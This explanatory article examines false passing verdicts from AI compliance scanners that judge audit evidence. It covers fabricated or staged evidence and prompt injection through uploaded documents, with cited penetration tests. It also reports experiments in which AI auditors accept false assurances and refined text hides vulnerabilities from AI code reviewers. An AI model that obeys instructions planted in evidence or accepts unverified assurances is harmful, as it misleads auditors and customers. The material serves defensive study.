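# False passing reports from AI compliance scanners: manipulated evidence and independent sampling

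## What an AI compliance scanner does and what a pass means

An AI compliance scanner is software that uses an AI model to read audit evidence and pass or fail each control. A control is a measure that an organisation says it operates, such as removing a person's access within a day of their leaving or backing up a database every night. Audit evidence is the records used to judge whether a control works. Most of it is screenshots, log files, written policies, lists of user accounts, and tickets, which staff use to request work and record its completion.

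The conclusions go into a compliance report, which the organisation shows to people who want to know whether they can trust it. For a US company that handles other companies' data, such as a cloud host or a payroll processor, this is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An independent accountant examines the company's controls over customer data and signs an opinion on them. The accountant judges the controls against the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A report need not cover all five categories in that title, and many cover only security. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, objects to the common phrase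 "SOC 2 certification" because the customer gets an accountant's opinion, and two companies' reports may differ considerably in what they cover.

Other compliance regimes produce similarly large amounts of evidence. Under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a certification body does issue a certificate. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard for businesses that store, process or transmit card data. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires public companies to document and test their financial controls every year.

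### Design and operation

Auditors test separately whether a control would do its job if everyone followed it and whether people do follow it. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of financial controls, calls the first design effectiveness and the second operating effectiveness. SOC 2 reports make the same distinction. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on design, while a Type 2 report also gives an opinion on operation throughout a stated period and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

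METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, lists a control in its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) under which it "conducts access reviews on a quarterly basis" and tracks the required changes to completion. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. A reader may infer that the access review is sensibly designed, but the opinion does not address whether anyone carried one out that spring.

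METR itself chose the quarterly schedule. The AICPA refers only to reviewing access "on a periodic basis", and METR's quarterly commitment makes that precise enough to test.

Even a Type 2 opinion depends on the length of the period it covers. *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from the travel management company ATPI, covers the three months from December 2024 to February 2025, when a quarterly control would fall due about once. The report of Discourse (2026), a company that hosts discussion forums, covers a full year, but the auditor inspected agendas for its quarterly management meeting from only a sample of quarters. Such sampling is ordinary audit practice, but it means that "operated effectively throughout the period" is a conclusion from part of the record.

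A pass on a repeating control is therefore a claim about every time the control should have run, but one good screenshot supports that claim for only one of those times. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns readers of SOC 2 reports about this problem, which it calls the "test of one". A report also doesn't cover anything after the last day of its reporting period. In *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance* (Dina, 2026), Lewis Carhart, chief executive of the compliance software company Comp AI, gives the example of a firm that finishes its SOC 2 audit and two weeks later deploys an AI agent with access to customer data.

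### The parties

The audited organisation, which accountants call the service organisation, runs the controls and supplies the evidence. The tool provider sells it the compliance software. The service auditor is the independent accountant who examines the controls and signs the report. The customer uses the report to decide whether to hand over its data to the audited organisation. As the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* defines these roles, the audited organisation is a client of both the auditor and the tool provider. The customer usually has no contract with the auditor or the tool provider.

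In METR's report, METR is the audited organisation and lists Vanta as its compliance platform. The firm Insight Assurance signed the opinion, and the intended readers include METR's users, business partners and regulators.

The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that most tool providers cannot sign a SOC 2 report themselves because they are not accounting firms. A scanner's pass is therefore never itself the auditor's opinion. It may support one, and assurance standards govern how far an auditor may rely on it. Inside a company, the pass may go straight from the scanner to a dashboard and then to a manager who has no reason to doubt it.

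### One control through the scanner

An imaginary company uses an AI scanner and has a control worded like METR's. People do the review that the control requires. Schellman, an audit firm, says the review starts with full lists of user accounts and their privileges for every system in scope. System administrators then check the privileged accounts soon after the lists are extracted, while they are still current.

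The scanner first collects evidence. It connects to the company's systems and can pull the account list from the login system, the staff list from the personnel records and the removal tickets from the ticketing system. The reviewer's sheet, which records a decision for each account, may exist only as a file on a laptop. In that case, someone uploads the file or a screenshot of it.

Next, the scanner extracts information from the evidence. Logs and spreadsheets already hold text in rows and columns. With a screenshot, a model has to identify from the image which system it shows, who did the review, when, and what the reviewer decided about each account.

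The scanner then matches what it extracted to the requirement, meaning both the company's own control and the criterion the control serves. To meet the requirement as worded, the evidence must show that someone did a review each quarter, that the review covered the systems in scope, and that someone made the changes it called for.

The model then returns a pass or a fail. Suppose the reviewer marked three accounts for removal, but the tickets show only two removals. The correct verdict is a fail, even though a dated and signed review sheet is on file. A model that checks only whether the sheet exists will return a pass.

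Last, the scanner puts the verdict in a report, perhaps with a sentence of reasoning. Each stage uses only the previous stage's output, so if the account list left out a system at the start, the verdict will not cover that system, however careful the verdict stage is.

### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Compliance software was checking controls long before language models existed, and much of what it does still needs no model. For example, to check whether a database is encrypted, the software asks the cloud provider whether the encryption setting is on or off. Under a fixed rule, the check passes if the setting is on. The same setting always gives the same result, and anyone can repeat the query.

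Such checks have gaps in coverage and timing. KPMG gives the example of a tool that may confirm encryption for every database it monitors, while somebody still has to establish that it monitors all the relevant ones. Timing matters for branch protection, a setting that stops programmers from changing the main copy of the code without approval. Staff can switch it off and on again, so finding it on today proves little about whether it was on in March. But a working rule is very rarely wrong about what the setting was at the moment of the query.

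Other checks rely on a model's judgement of a document. The model may have to decide whether a sheet records a completed review or a half-filled template, or whether reviews in January and June count as "quarterly", and it can misread the document. It also depends on a document that a person made, often the same person whose work is being tested. AS 2201 ranks tests by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performance. Re-performance means doing the test again from the source records, the original entries in the system where the event took place, without relying on the first result. A scanner that reads a review sheet is inspecting a document, while one that itself compares the account list with the staff list comes closer to re-performance. If the dashboard shows the same green tick for both, the reader cannot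 tell which kind of test produced a given pass.

### How widely companies use these tools

The use of AI to test controls is growing from a low base. In a May 2026 survey of Sarbanes-Oxley programmes by the accounting firm Deloitte, 4% of companies said they used AI for this and 58% said they planned to, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools*. The average programme in that survey took about 20,000 hours, which partly explains the interest. Reported use was higher in a late 2025 survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which asked a broader question. Of 373 senior internal audit leaders in North America, 19% reported extensive use of AI in fieldwork, the stage at which auditors gather and test evidence, and another 39% reported occasional use. That could include anything from drafting a memo to giving a verdict.

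Petual, whose AI software tests Sarbanes-Oxley controls, has more than 50 public companies as customers. Comp AI, founded in January 2025, has more than 1,000 customers for its agents, which gather evidence and monitor controls. In August, Deloitte (2026) launched its own AI suite for this kind of work. These figures don't show how many passes a model gave without a person checking them, which is what a customer relying on a pass would most want to know.

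### Twelve hundred verdicts

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete, and later calculations will use the same figures. A large company runs a scanner over 1,200 controls. The scanner passes 1,080 of them and fails 120. Someone who knew the truth about every control would see this:

| | Control worked | Control failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner gave a pass | 1,026 | 54 | 1,080 |
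| Scanner gave a fail | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 1,038 | 162 | 1,200 |

The 54 are false passes. A false pass is a control marked as passed when it failed or when the evidence doesn't show that it worked. This example assumes all 54 failed, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is (1,026 + 108) / 1,200, or 94.5%. This figure, which a vendor would advertise, is close to useless for judging a pass because most controls in this company work. Software that passed all 1,200 without opening any files would still score 1,038 / 1,200, or 86.5%.

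Two other measures are more useful. The false-pass share is false passes divided by all passes, here 54 / 1,080, or 5%. A customer can use it to judge how likely a passed control is to be wrong. The miss rate is false passes divided by all controls that truly failed, here 54 / 162, or one third. A security manager can use it to see what share of the broken controls the scanner passed. Both measures count the same 54 controls, so a seller can truthfully quote the 5% for a scanner that misses one in three broken controls.

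The false-pass share also depends heavily on the company being scanned. At a healthier company, where only 30 of the 1,200 controls truly fail, the same scanner with the same miss rate would wrongly pass 10 of them. The false-pass share would drop below 1%, even though the scanner is no better at catching failures.

The false passes are also concentrated in one group. Passes that rest on screenshots that staff uploaded make up a ninth of all passes but nearly three quarters of the false ones. Of the 1,080 passes, 120 rest on these screenshots, and 40 of those, or one in three, are false. (These 120 passes are separate from the 120 fails in the table.) The other 960 rest on data that the scanner read directly from the company's systems, and 14 of those, or about one in seventy, are false. The 5% average is far from the rate in either group.

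### Why a false pass stays hidden

When a scanner fails a control, the control's owner gets a notice, looks up the records, and either fixes the problem or sends in better evidence. In the example, this process will eventually turn up the 12 fails that the scanner got wrong, because the owners of those controls have a reason to prove the mistake. No one gets a notice about a pass. The owner is content and the manager has one less item on the list, so neither has a reason to question the result.

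The company's own log of corrected verdicts will then show 12 errors in 1,200, which suggests 99% accuracy, but the scanner actually made 66 errors. Every correction in the log changes a fail to a pass, so if the tool provider uses the log to improve the scanner, the corrections will push it only toward leniency.

The published report also gives passes less attention than exceptions. In Discourse's report, a test without a finding gets a single line, "No exceptions noted", and in the closing section management comments only on exceptions. ATPI's report has the same layout. This is reasonable when a competent person has done each test, but the customer has only a short description of what the auditor inspected to tell a well-supported pass from a poor one.

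AS 2201 notes that a conclusion that a control is not working can generally rest on less evidence than a conclusion that it is. A company that re-examines its fails and files its passes without review is therefore giving the extra scrutiny to the conclusions that need less evidence. By the end of the quarter, its staff have reviewed all 120 fails, but nobody has checked the model's 40 false passes that rest on screenshots.

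## How a failed control comes out as a pass

In the access review described earlier, the reviewer marked three accounts for removal, but the tickets show only two removals. In this example, the review covers the second quarter of 2026, and the third account belongs to a contractor who left in April and can still log in. The scanner can pass this failed control in ten ways, most of which require no dishonesty. Four begin before it reads anything, three arise while it reads, and three arise when it reaches a verdict.

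### Fabricated and edited records

The control's owner uploads an image of a third removal ticket that never existed, or changes the reviewer's decision on the third account from "remove" to "keep", so that two removals are enough. The scanner then reads the files correctly and passes the control because the false evidence supports a pass.

Falsified records are common in workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports that culprits created false physical documents in 39% of cases and altered real ones in 33%. For electronic files, both figures were 28%. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment. But these are known frauds, mostly thefts, so the percentages describe people who already had something to hide and can't be used to estimate how often compliance staff falsify an access review.

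Generative AI has made false records cheaper to produce, and expense receipts are the best-measured example. AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims, found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025. By September the share was about 14%, according to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW, 2025). PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that it had reached 70.8% by mid-May 2026, with 1,471 AI-made receipts, averaging about $100 each, from 745 employees at 174 companies. AppZen's co-founder Verma Kunal told the treasury news site CTMfile that fakes are still "an extremely small percentage of all receipts". The figures, which come from a company that sells detection software, therefore show that people who fake receipts have changed their tools, but not how many more people now fake them.

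Survey evidence is less specific. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), more than half of respondents had seen AI document forgery increase over two years, and 55% expected a significant increase over the next two. Only 7% thought their organisation was more than moderately prepared for AI-powered fraud. ACFE sent the survey to 77,392 members and got 713 usable replies, so people with experiences to report may be over-represented. Accounting Today's *34% of internal auditors unsure if they were targets of AI-enabled fraud* reports that 18% of the internal audit leaders the IIA surveyed knew of at least one AI-enabled fraud attempt on their organisation, and 34% were unsure. Those attempts include phishing emails as well as false documents.

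However, Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the audit firm MHA, said in City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* in January 2026 that his firm had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying falsified data. None of these figures measures falsified compliance evidence, so they can't give a rate of falsification for access reviews.

Fabrication usually involves bad faith, though the person doing it may not see it that way. PYMNTS describes a survey of US and UK employees in which some had used AI to recreate a receipt they had lost. Similarly, a manager might do a review in June, keep no record, and write one in September with a June date. The review may well have happened, but the backdated record isn't evidence that it did, so the pass is still false.

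The clearest sign of a false ticket is in the ticketing system, where the ticket number is missing or belongs to something else. The file may also contain signs of forgery, such as a mismatched font or a review dated on a public holiday, but these signs are unreliable. PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses* reports that SAP Concur, a large expense platform, now tells its customers "Do not trust your eyes". In ACFE's cases, tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, while examining documents exposed 5%.

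### Staged settings and the wrong system

A genuine screenshot can be just as misleading. An administrator could disable the contractor's account, capture the screen, and then restore the account. The screenshot would accurately show what the system displayed at that moment. A scanner connected directly to the login system would get the same misleading result if it ran its query while the account was disabled.

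In a more innocent version, the administrator notices on the day of the audit that a setting is off, turns it on and leaves it on. The screenshot is accurate for that day but does not show that the setting was off in the months before. In both versions, the system's change history records when the setting changed and who changed it, but the screenshot shows no sign of the change.

US prosecutors have alleged that a government contractor's manager staged a system for human assessors. The US Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) concerns a cloud platform used by the US Army and other government customers. The department alleges that the manager concealed deficiencies from outside assessors in 2020 and 2021 and told others to hide "the true state of the system during testing and demonstrations" (quoted in ClearanceJobs,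 2025). The law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*, adds that the manager allegedly submitted documents knowing they were materially false.

These are accusations in an indictment and don't involve AI, but they are relevant to one proposed remedy. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, suggested to City AM that auditors may need to be present when a client generates key evidence. Their presence makes it harder to edit an image, but does much less against a system prepared before they arrived. An assessor at a demonstration can at least ask to see another screen, which a scanner reading an uploaded screenshot normally can't do.

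Evidence can also come from the wrong place or time. Many companies keep a test copy of an important system, where programmers try out changes, and its screens look like the real ones. Someone might upload the account list from the test copy, in which the contractor never had an account, or upload the first-quarter review sheet for the second quarter. Either can easily be an honest mistake. The file often shows the system's name, its web address or the date, unless the person who took the screenshot cropped it out.

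The US Department of Justice alleged that in December 2020 Georgia Tech and its research corporation gave the Defense Department a security score of 98, supposedly for the whole campus. According to the allegation, the score was based on a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment, and the campus had no single IT system to score. The case ended in an $875,000 settlement in 2025, so no court ruled on the claim. If the allegation was right, a reader who saw only the score could not have noticed the problem.

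### Exports with the failing cases left out

Suppose someone exports the review sheet with a filter that keeps only completed decisions. The exported sheet has two accounts marked for removal, the tickets show two removals, and the scanner finds a match. Every row in the export is accurate, but the contractor's row is missing, and the model cannot detect this from the rows it received.

Some people leave records out on purpose. Culprits destroyed or withheld physical documents in 19% of ACFE's cases and deleted or withheld electronic files in 17%. One respondent to ACFE's technology survey said that often "fraud is related to what is not put into the system".

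But a filter that a colleague forgot to clear has the same effect. *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, describes the problem at audit firms under investigation. These firms handle evidence professionally, and poor cooperation can increase their fines, yet they still gave the regulator incomplete material because they applied search logic wrongly and made errors in technical processing. One firm deleted what may have been a substantial number of its audit team's emails after the investigation had started, and nobody adequately explained how. The FRC calls the deletion concerning but does not call it deliberate.

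Like a regulator, whoever receives an export sees only what they are given, but they have less power to ask questions. The file looks the same whether someone left rows out deliberately or a careless filter dropped them. To find out that rows are missing, someone has to check the source system and count how many rows the export should have had.

### Statements and instructions inside a document

The remaining routes can turn complete and genuine evidence into a false pass. The company's upload might include the review sheet, the two tickets and a covering memo stating that IT removed every account the reviewer had marked. Whoever wrote the memo may believe it. An auditor would give it about as much weight as an answer to a question, and asking questions is the weakest kind of test in the PCAOB's ranking. A model may accept the memo's claim as fact and pass the control, even with the two tickets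 in the same folder.

A failed control can come out as a pass because the language model receives its instructions and the evidence in the same input, called the context window. The scanner's developer writes the instructions, such as the wording of the control and the question of whether the evidence meets it. The software adds the text of the evidence and splits everything into tokens, which are short fragments of text. The model then calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it and repeats this until it has produced a verdict. A memo that describes a successful review makes "pass" a more likely continuation, even if nothing else in the folder supports it.

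The same mechanism can make a model follow an instruction in an untrusted document that the developer wanted it only to examine. Security specialists call this prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem is hard to fix by comparing it with an older weakness in databases. Attackers could once type text into a web form and have the database run it as a command. Programmers can stop this by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

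David C argues that a language model does not separate instructions from data, because it handles everything as tokens to continue. Developers can make manipulation harder by labeling the evidence as evidence, or by training the model to give their own instructions priority. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that labels and warnings "do not create a hard security boundary", and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. For a scanner, this also blurs the line between a statement and an instruction, since both are text in the input that can shift the verdict.

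Requiring the uploader to log in doesn't solve this. A login identifies who sent the file, but not who wrote each sentence in it or whether those sentences are true. It also doesn't separate the file's text from the developer's instructions in the model's input. The uploader may be an honest employee forwarding a supplier's document, or the control's owner, who is authorized to log in and wants the control to pass.

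Testers have found the weakness in AI systems built for business use. *How a 30-Word PDF Approved Unsafe Products for Shipment* (Mound, 2026) describes a penetration test, an authorised attempt to defeat a system, in which a retailer's AI product-compliance checker accepted a manipulated document from a properly logged-in user. In *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security consultancy Kroll reports using an uploaded image to get a retailer's AI refund checker to approve a refund that should have gone to manual review. Kroll completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025 and reports that its AI security tests frequently found prompt injection. Both firms sell such tests. Neither system was an audit scanner, but each did the same job of reading a document from an interested party and giving a verdict for the business to act on.

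The person who uploads a file may not know that it contains text written to steer a model. The text may even be innocent, such as directions that an author wrote for an AI drafting assistant and forgot to delete. It stays in the file, so a reviewer who inspects everything the model received can find it.

### Misread tables, dates and images

Here the evidence is sound, but the model misreads it. The company exports three removal tickets, and the third is marked "cancelled". The model takes the third ticket's status from the row above and counts three completed removals.

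A model can also pass a failed control by misreading a date. For example, a London office does its first-quarter review late, on 3 April, and writes the date as 03/04/2026. A model that reads this in the American order gets 4 March, which falls inside the quarter, and passes the review. The model may also mistake an empty tick box for a ticked one if the screenshot is small or blurred.

Nobody acts in bad faith in any of these cases, and the file is intact, so anyone who compares it with what the scanner extracted will see the difference. The sentence of reasoning beside the verdict is less helpful. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) notes that an AI-written audit report can describe a policy passage correctly and still cite invalid evidence.

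*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the regulator FRC, lists deficient output as one of three risks to audit quality from AI tools. *The risks and rewards of AI*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm RPC, gives hallucinations (content the model made up), omissions and distortions as examples.

A scanner's misreadings also tend to repeat. A tired person who misreads one date will probably read the next one correctly, but a scanner that reads London's dates in American order may do so on every sheet from that office, at least when the day is 12 or lower. A higher day would reveal the mistake, because there is no thirteenth month. This is a systematic error, meaning one that has a single cause and recurs under the same conditions, so if one sheet has been misread, dozens of others may have been too.

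### Policies, gaps and old results at the verdict

The company's access policy requires a quarterly review and prompt removal of unneeded accounts. The scanner finds the policy in the evidence folder, compares it with the requirement and passes the control. The two match closely, probably because the company based the policy on the requirement. A real review sheet, full of account names and initials, looks much less like the requirement. A model that judges evidence by its resemblance to the requirement may therefore favour the policy, even though it is weaker evidence.

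A policy can support a conclusion about a control's design, but it can't show that anyone followed it in a given quarter. The accounting firm AAFCPAs warns against confusing the two in *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny*, written after public allegations that some compliance platforms had overstated how well controls worked. The firm recommends judging policies by whether people carry them out consistently over time.

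Some tools are designed to compare policies with requirements. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) describes one that suggests how far a company's written policies cover each control, lists the missing elements and leaves the decision to an expert. That is a sensible way to improve a policy, but the result is misleading when a dashboard reports "covered" as "passed". The FRC calls this type of error misuse of output. Its example is an auditor relying on a plausible-looking result from a tool that was built for a different task.

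An approval has a similar limit. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a recorded approval as evidence that a specific decision is on record. The approver's identity and authority, and the version of the policy that applied, need separate checks. So a manager's signature on the review sheet doesn't prove that IT removed the contractor's account. These errors can happen without bad faith. A reader who follows the scanner's citation can see them, because it leads to a policy or a signature but no record of the removal.

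Missing evidence is harder to notice. For example, a scanner may query the ticketing system for overdue removals after its permission to read that system expired in May. The list comes back empty, just as it would if no removals were overdue, so a rule that checks for an empty list passes the control. A model has a similar problem if the software allows it to answer only pass or fail, because it must choose one even when the evidence is insufficient. A reader of the file may notice that something is missing, but they need the connection log or the ticketing system itself to learn why.

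Finally, a pass can remain on the dashboard after its evidence is out of date. If the first-quarter review was in order but nobody has uploaded the second-quarter sheet, the dashboard keeps showing the first-quarter pass until something replaces it. The scanner's requirements can also be out of date. If the company moved from half-yearly to quarterly reviews in January, a scanner still using the old schedule will accept one review where there should be two. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes that each finding identify the policy version, so that later reviewers can judge an event by the rule in force at the time. Carelessness alone can cause either mistake, and the dates usually reveal both.

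### What a second look at the file can find

A second person who opens the same file can catch mistakes the scanner made in reading or judging it. But if the file is a filtered export or a genuine screenshot of a staged setting, even a careful reviewer will agree with the scanner. In the example of 1,200 controls, rereading the 120 uploaded screenshots would expose the passes where the model misread a clear image, but would probably confirm those where the image itself was false.

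When a scanner reads data directly from the company's systems, no employee handles the file on the way, which removes one opportunity for error. Staged settings, systems that nobody connected, expired permissions and old results can still produce false passes, and any of them could have caused the 14 among the other 960.

| Route to a false pass | Does it need bad faith? | Could a reader notice it from the file alone? | What does the source record add? |
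|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or edited record | Usually | Sometimes, if the forgery is poor | The original entry is missing or different |
| Setting switched on for the screenshot | Usually | No | The change history has the times and the user |
| Wrong system or period | No | Often, from a system name or date | The right system's entries for the right period |
| Export without the failing cases | No | Rarely | The full number of rows |
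| Document that asserts compliance | No | Yes, if no record supports the claim | Whether the event took place |
| Text addressed to the model | Usually from its author, not always from the uploader | Yes, with everything the model received | The true outcome of the control |
| Misread table, date or image | No | Yes, by comparing the file with the extracted data | Confirmation of the correct reading |
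| Policy taken as proof of practice | No | Yes | Whether anyone followed the policy |
| Missing evidence counted as a pass | No | Partly: the gap may show, but its cause does not | Whether the work was complete or the query failed |
| Last period's result carried forward | No | Usually, from the dates | What happened in the current period |

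## What experiments show about AI assessors and false evidence

Several ways of getting a false pass depend on how a model responds to a reassuring statement, such as a memo saying that IT removed every account. The most direct measurements come from software security, where companies use language models to look for flaws in code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when a model receives code with false notes about it.

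### Code audits with false notes

Liu and Gao took their code samples from PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program). For each security repair, PrimeVul has the function before and after the fix. A good auditor should call the old version vulnerable and the repaired one safe. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits using 916 such pairs and eleven model configurations.

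They also wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation in a function, it lists the safety checks that protect the operation and the ones that are missing. Each model then judged functions under some or all of six conditions:

| Notes supplied with the code | Content |
|---|---|
| None | The code alone |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reported |
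| Relevant true notes | Only the operations that the repair affected |
| Irrelevant true notes | Only concerns about other operations |
| False assurance | Vulnerable version: a claim that the missing check exists |
| False alarm | Repaired version: a claim that an existing check is missing or gives no protection |

One note contained a false assurance that line 12 checked a number before the program used it. Line 12 only ended the function, as anyone who read the code could see. Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that a difference in verdicts would come from the falsehood rather than the presence of notes.

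Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which chance could explain. False assurances made the models miss more vulnerable functions. deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. The share fell by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the largest drop in the study, and by 13 and 14 points for two Qwen models.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% with true notes. The alarm directed the model to the operation in question, where it found the supposedly missing check.

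Accuracy can hide how much a model trusts its notes, though. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable can't move much further in that direction, whatever an alarm claims. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

- Assurance shift = P(safe, given a false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes), for vulnerable functions
- Alarm shift = P(vulnerable, given a false alarm) − P(vulnerable, given true notes), for repaired functions
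- Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

An asymmetry of zero means the model follows both kinds of false note equally, and a positive value means it follows false assurances more than false alarms. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they fixed a hypothesis and an analysis script before running seven new models. In the new models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points toward "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. It was positive for six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

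The direction of the effect is better established than its size. On 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat's loss from false assurances shrank to 6 points, which was not statistically significant. But qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected on the original functions, lost 11 points on the new ones. The 19-point figure is the top of the range, and a buyer shouldn't expect a loss that large from every model.

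### Why models check alarms and accept assurances

Liu and Gao's explanation is that a model given an alarm checks the particular place where something is reported missing, while a model assured that the work is already done has a reason to move on. The answers fit this explanation. A word search, which undercounts disputes, found that deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances. When it accepted an assurance, it tended to restate it as fact.

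A rival explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, because the model has to establish that a check is missing rather than find one that exists. Liu and Gao tested this by giving deepseek-chat a separate task in which it only had to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the model could usually tell that an assurance was false when asked to check, but during the audit it often didn't check.

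The rival explanation may still be partly right. Some functions came with several false claims, and a single unrefuted one may be enough to mislead the model. Among 57 pairs, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. Liu and Gao ran this test on one model, and they add that training models to be agreeable could also contribute. They describe their own explanation as consistent with the answers, which does not prove it.

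### Warnings in the prompt and separate checks

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to distrust the notes. When Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim "to verify", detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. However, they had picked this wording because it did best on those same functions. On 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which chance could explain. Anyone who tunes a scanner's prompt on a few dozen familiar cases could overestimate the improvement in the same way.

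Liu and Gao tried two other ideas, which did no better. They printed the actual line of code next to the note that misdescribed it, but the models didn't use the contradiction. They also removed all assurances, true and false. This didn't improve detection where the assurances had been false, and it lowered detection by 10 points where they had been true.

Checking the notes in a separate step before the audit worked better. Another call to the model compared each claim with the code, and the audit then received the notes along with a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On the 300 fresh pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering detection when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose by 6 points under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant. In earlier trials,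 silently deleting the refuted claims had helped less than showing them as refuted.

The separate check is therefore a promising remedy with one clear success in two attempts, and it doubles the number of model calls.

### An experiment where false comments did little

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, ran a similar test and found almost no effect. Thornton wrote 100 samples of vulnerable code and added comments designed to reassure a reviewer, such as a claim that the security team had approved the code under a particular ticket number. Across eight models, the comments changed detection rates by at most about five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them.

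One possible reason for the difference is that Thornton's samples were easier. They were short, each had a single flaw, and conventional tools could confirm every flaw. A model that has recognised a familiar flaw has little reason to rely on the comments. But three weaker open models found only 53% to 72% of the flaws, and the comments didn't significantly affect them either, so easy samples can't fully explain the difference.

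The source of the claim may matter more. Thornton's reassurance came in comments, which anyone who edits the code can write. Liu and Gao's came as the output of an analysis tool, under a heading that described the analysis as exact for that function. If so, a false "compliant" in another system's export is more likely to mislead a scanner than the same word in an employee's memo. Neither experiment tested this.

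Thornton also never revised the comments. According to Liu and Gao, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) refined the text attached to code changes over repeated attempts and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in commercial use. Blunt messages sometimes backfired by raising suspicion. In compliance, a control's owner who gets a fail can usually upload new evidence and try again, so an owner who learns from each rejection is more like the attacker in Alexopoulos's study than the one in Thornton's.

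### The tested models and current ones

Liu and Gao tested models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). Most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. None came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the same models on audit work. The models fill in workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each met every marking criterion in about 29% of attempts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 33%. GPT-6 Astra reached 44% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 69%. So the models Liu and Gao used are clearly weaker at audit tasks than the best available ones.

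*SoK* (2025), a study of AI tools for code, compared six language models as flaw detectors and found that accuracy on honest inputs didn't predict robustness against manipulated ones. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other leading models had false-alarm rates between 10% and 50% when examining code. A model that tends to report flaws may lose little accuracy when given a false assurance, even if it relies on that assurance, as qwen-plus showed.

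*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) provides better evidence about leading models. Arslan simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each did one step and filed a report. He introduced an error at one step, and another model, acting as auditor, had to work out from the reports where the error began. An agent's report could include a line naming the step the agent suspected.

When none of the agents had named the right step, GPT-5 as auditor found it in 5% or 16% of cases, depending on which model had written the reports. Arslan then deleted only the line naming a suspect, leaving the observations in place, and GPT-5's success rate rose to 28% and 25%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 14% to 53% with one set of reports and from 46% to 77% with the other. The stated conclusion had kept both auditors from using evidence they already had.

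But Arslan doesn't recommend deleting conclusions everywhere. When the agents had named the right step, removing their conclusion lowered accuracy, in one case by 30 points. A second simulation, of software delivery, showed no clear loss. Whether to show the conclusion depends on how often it's right and whether the rest of the record is enough to work from.

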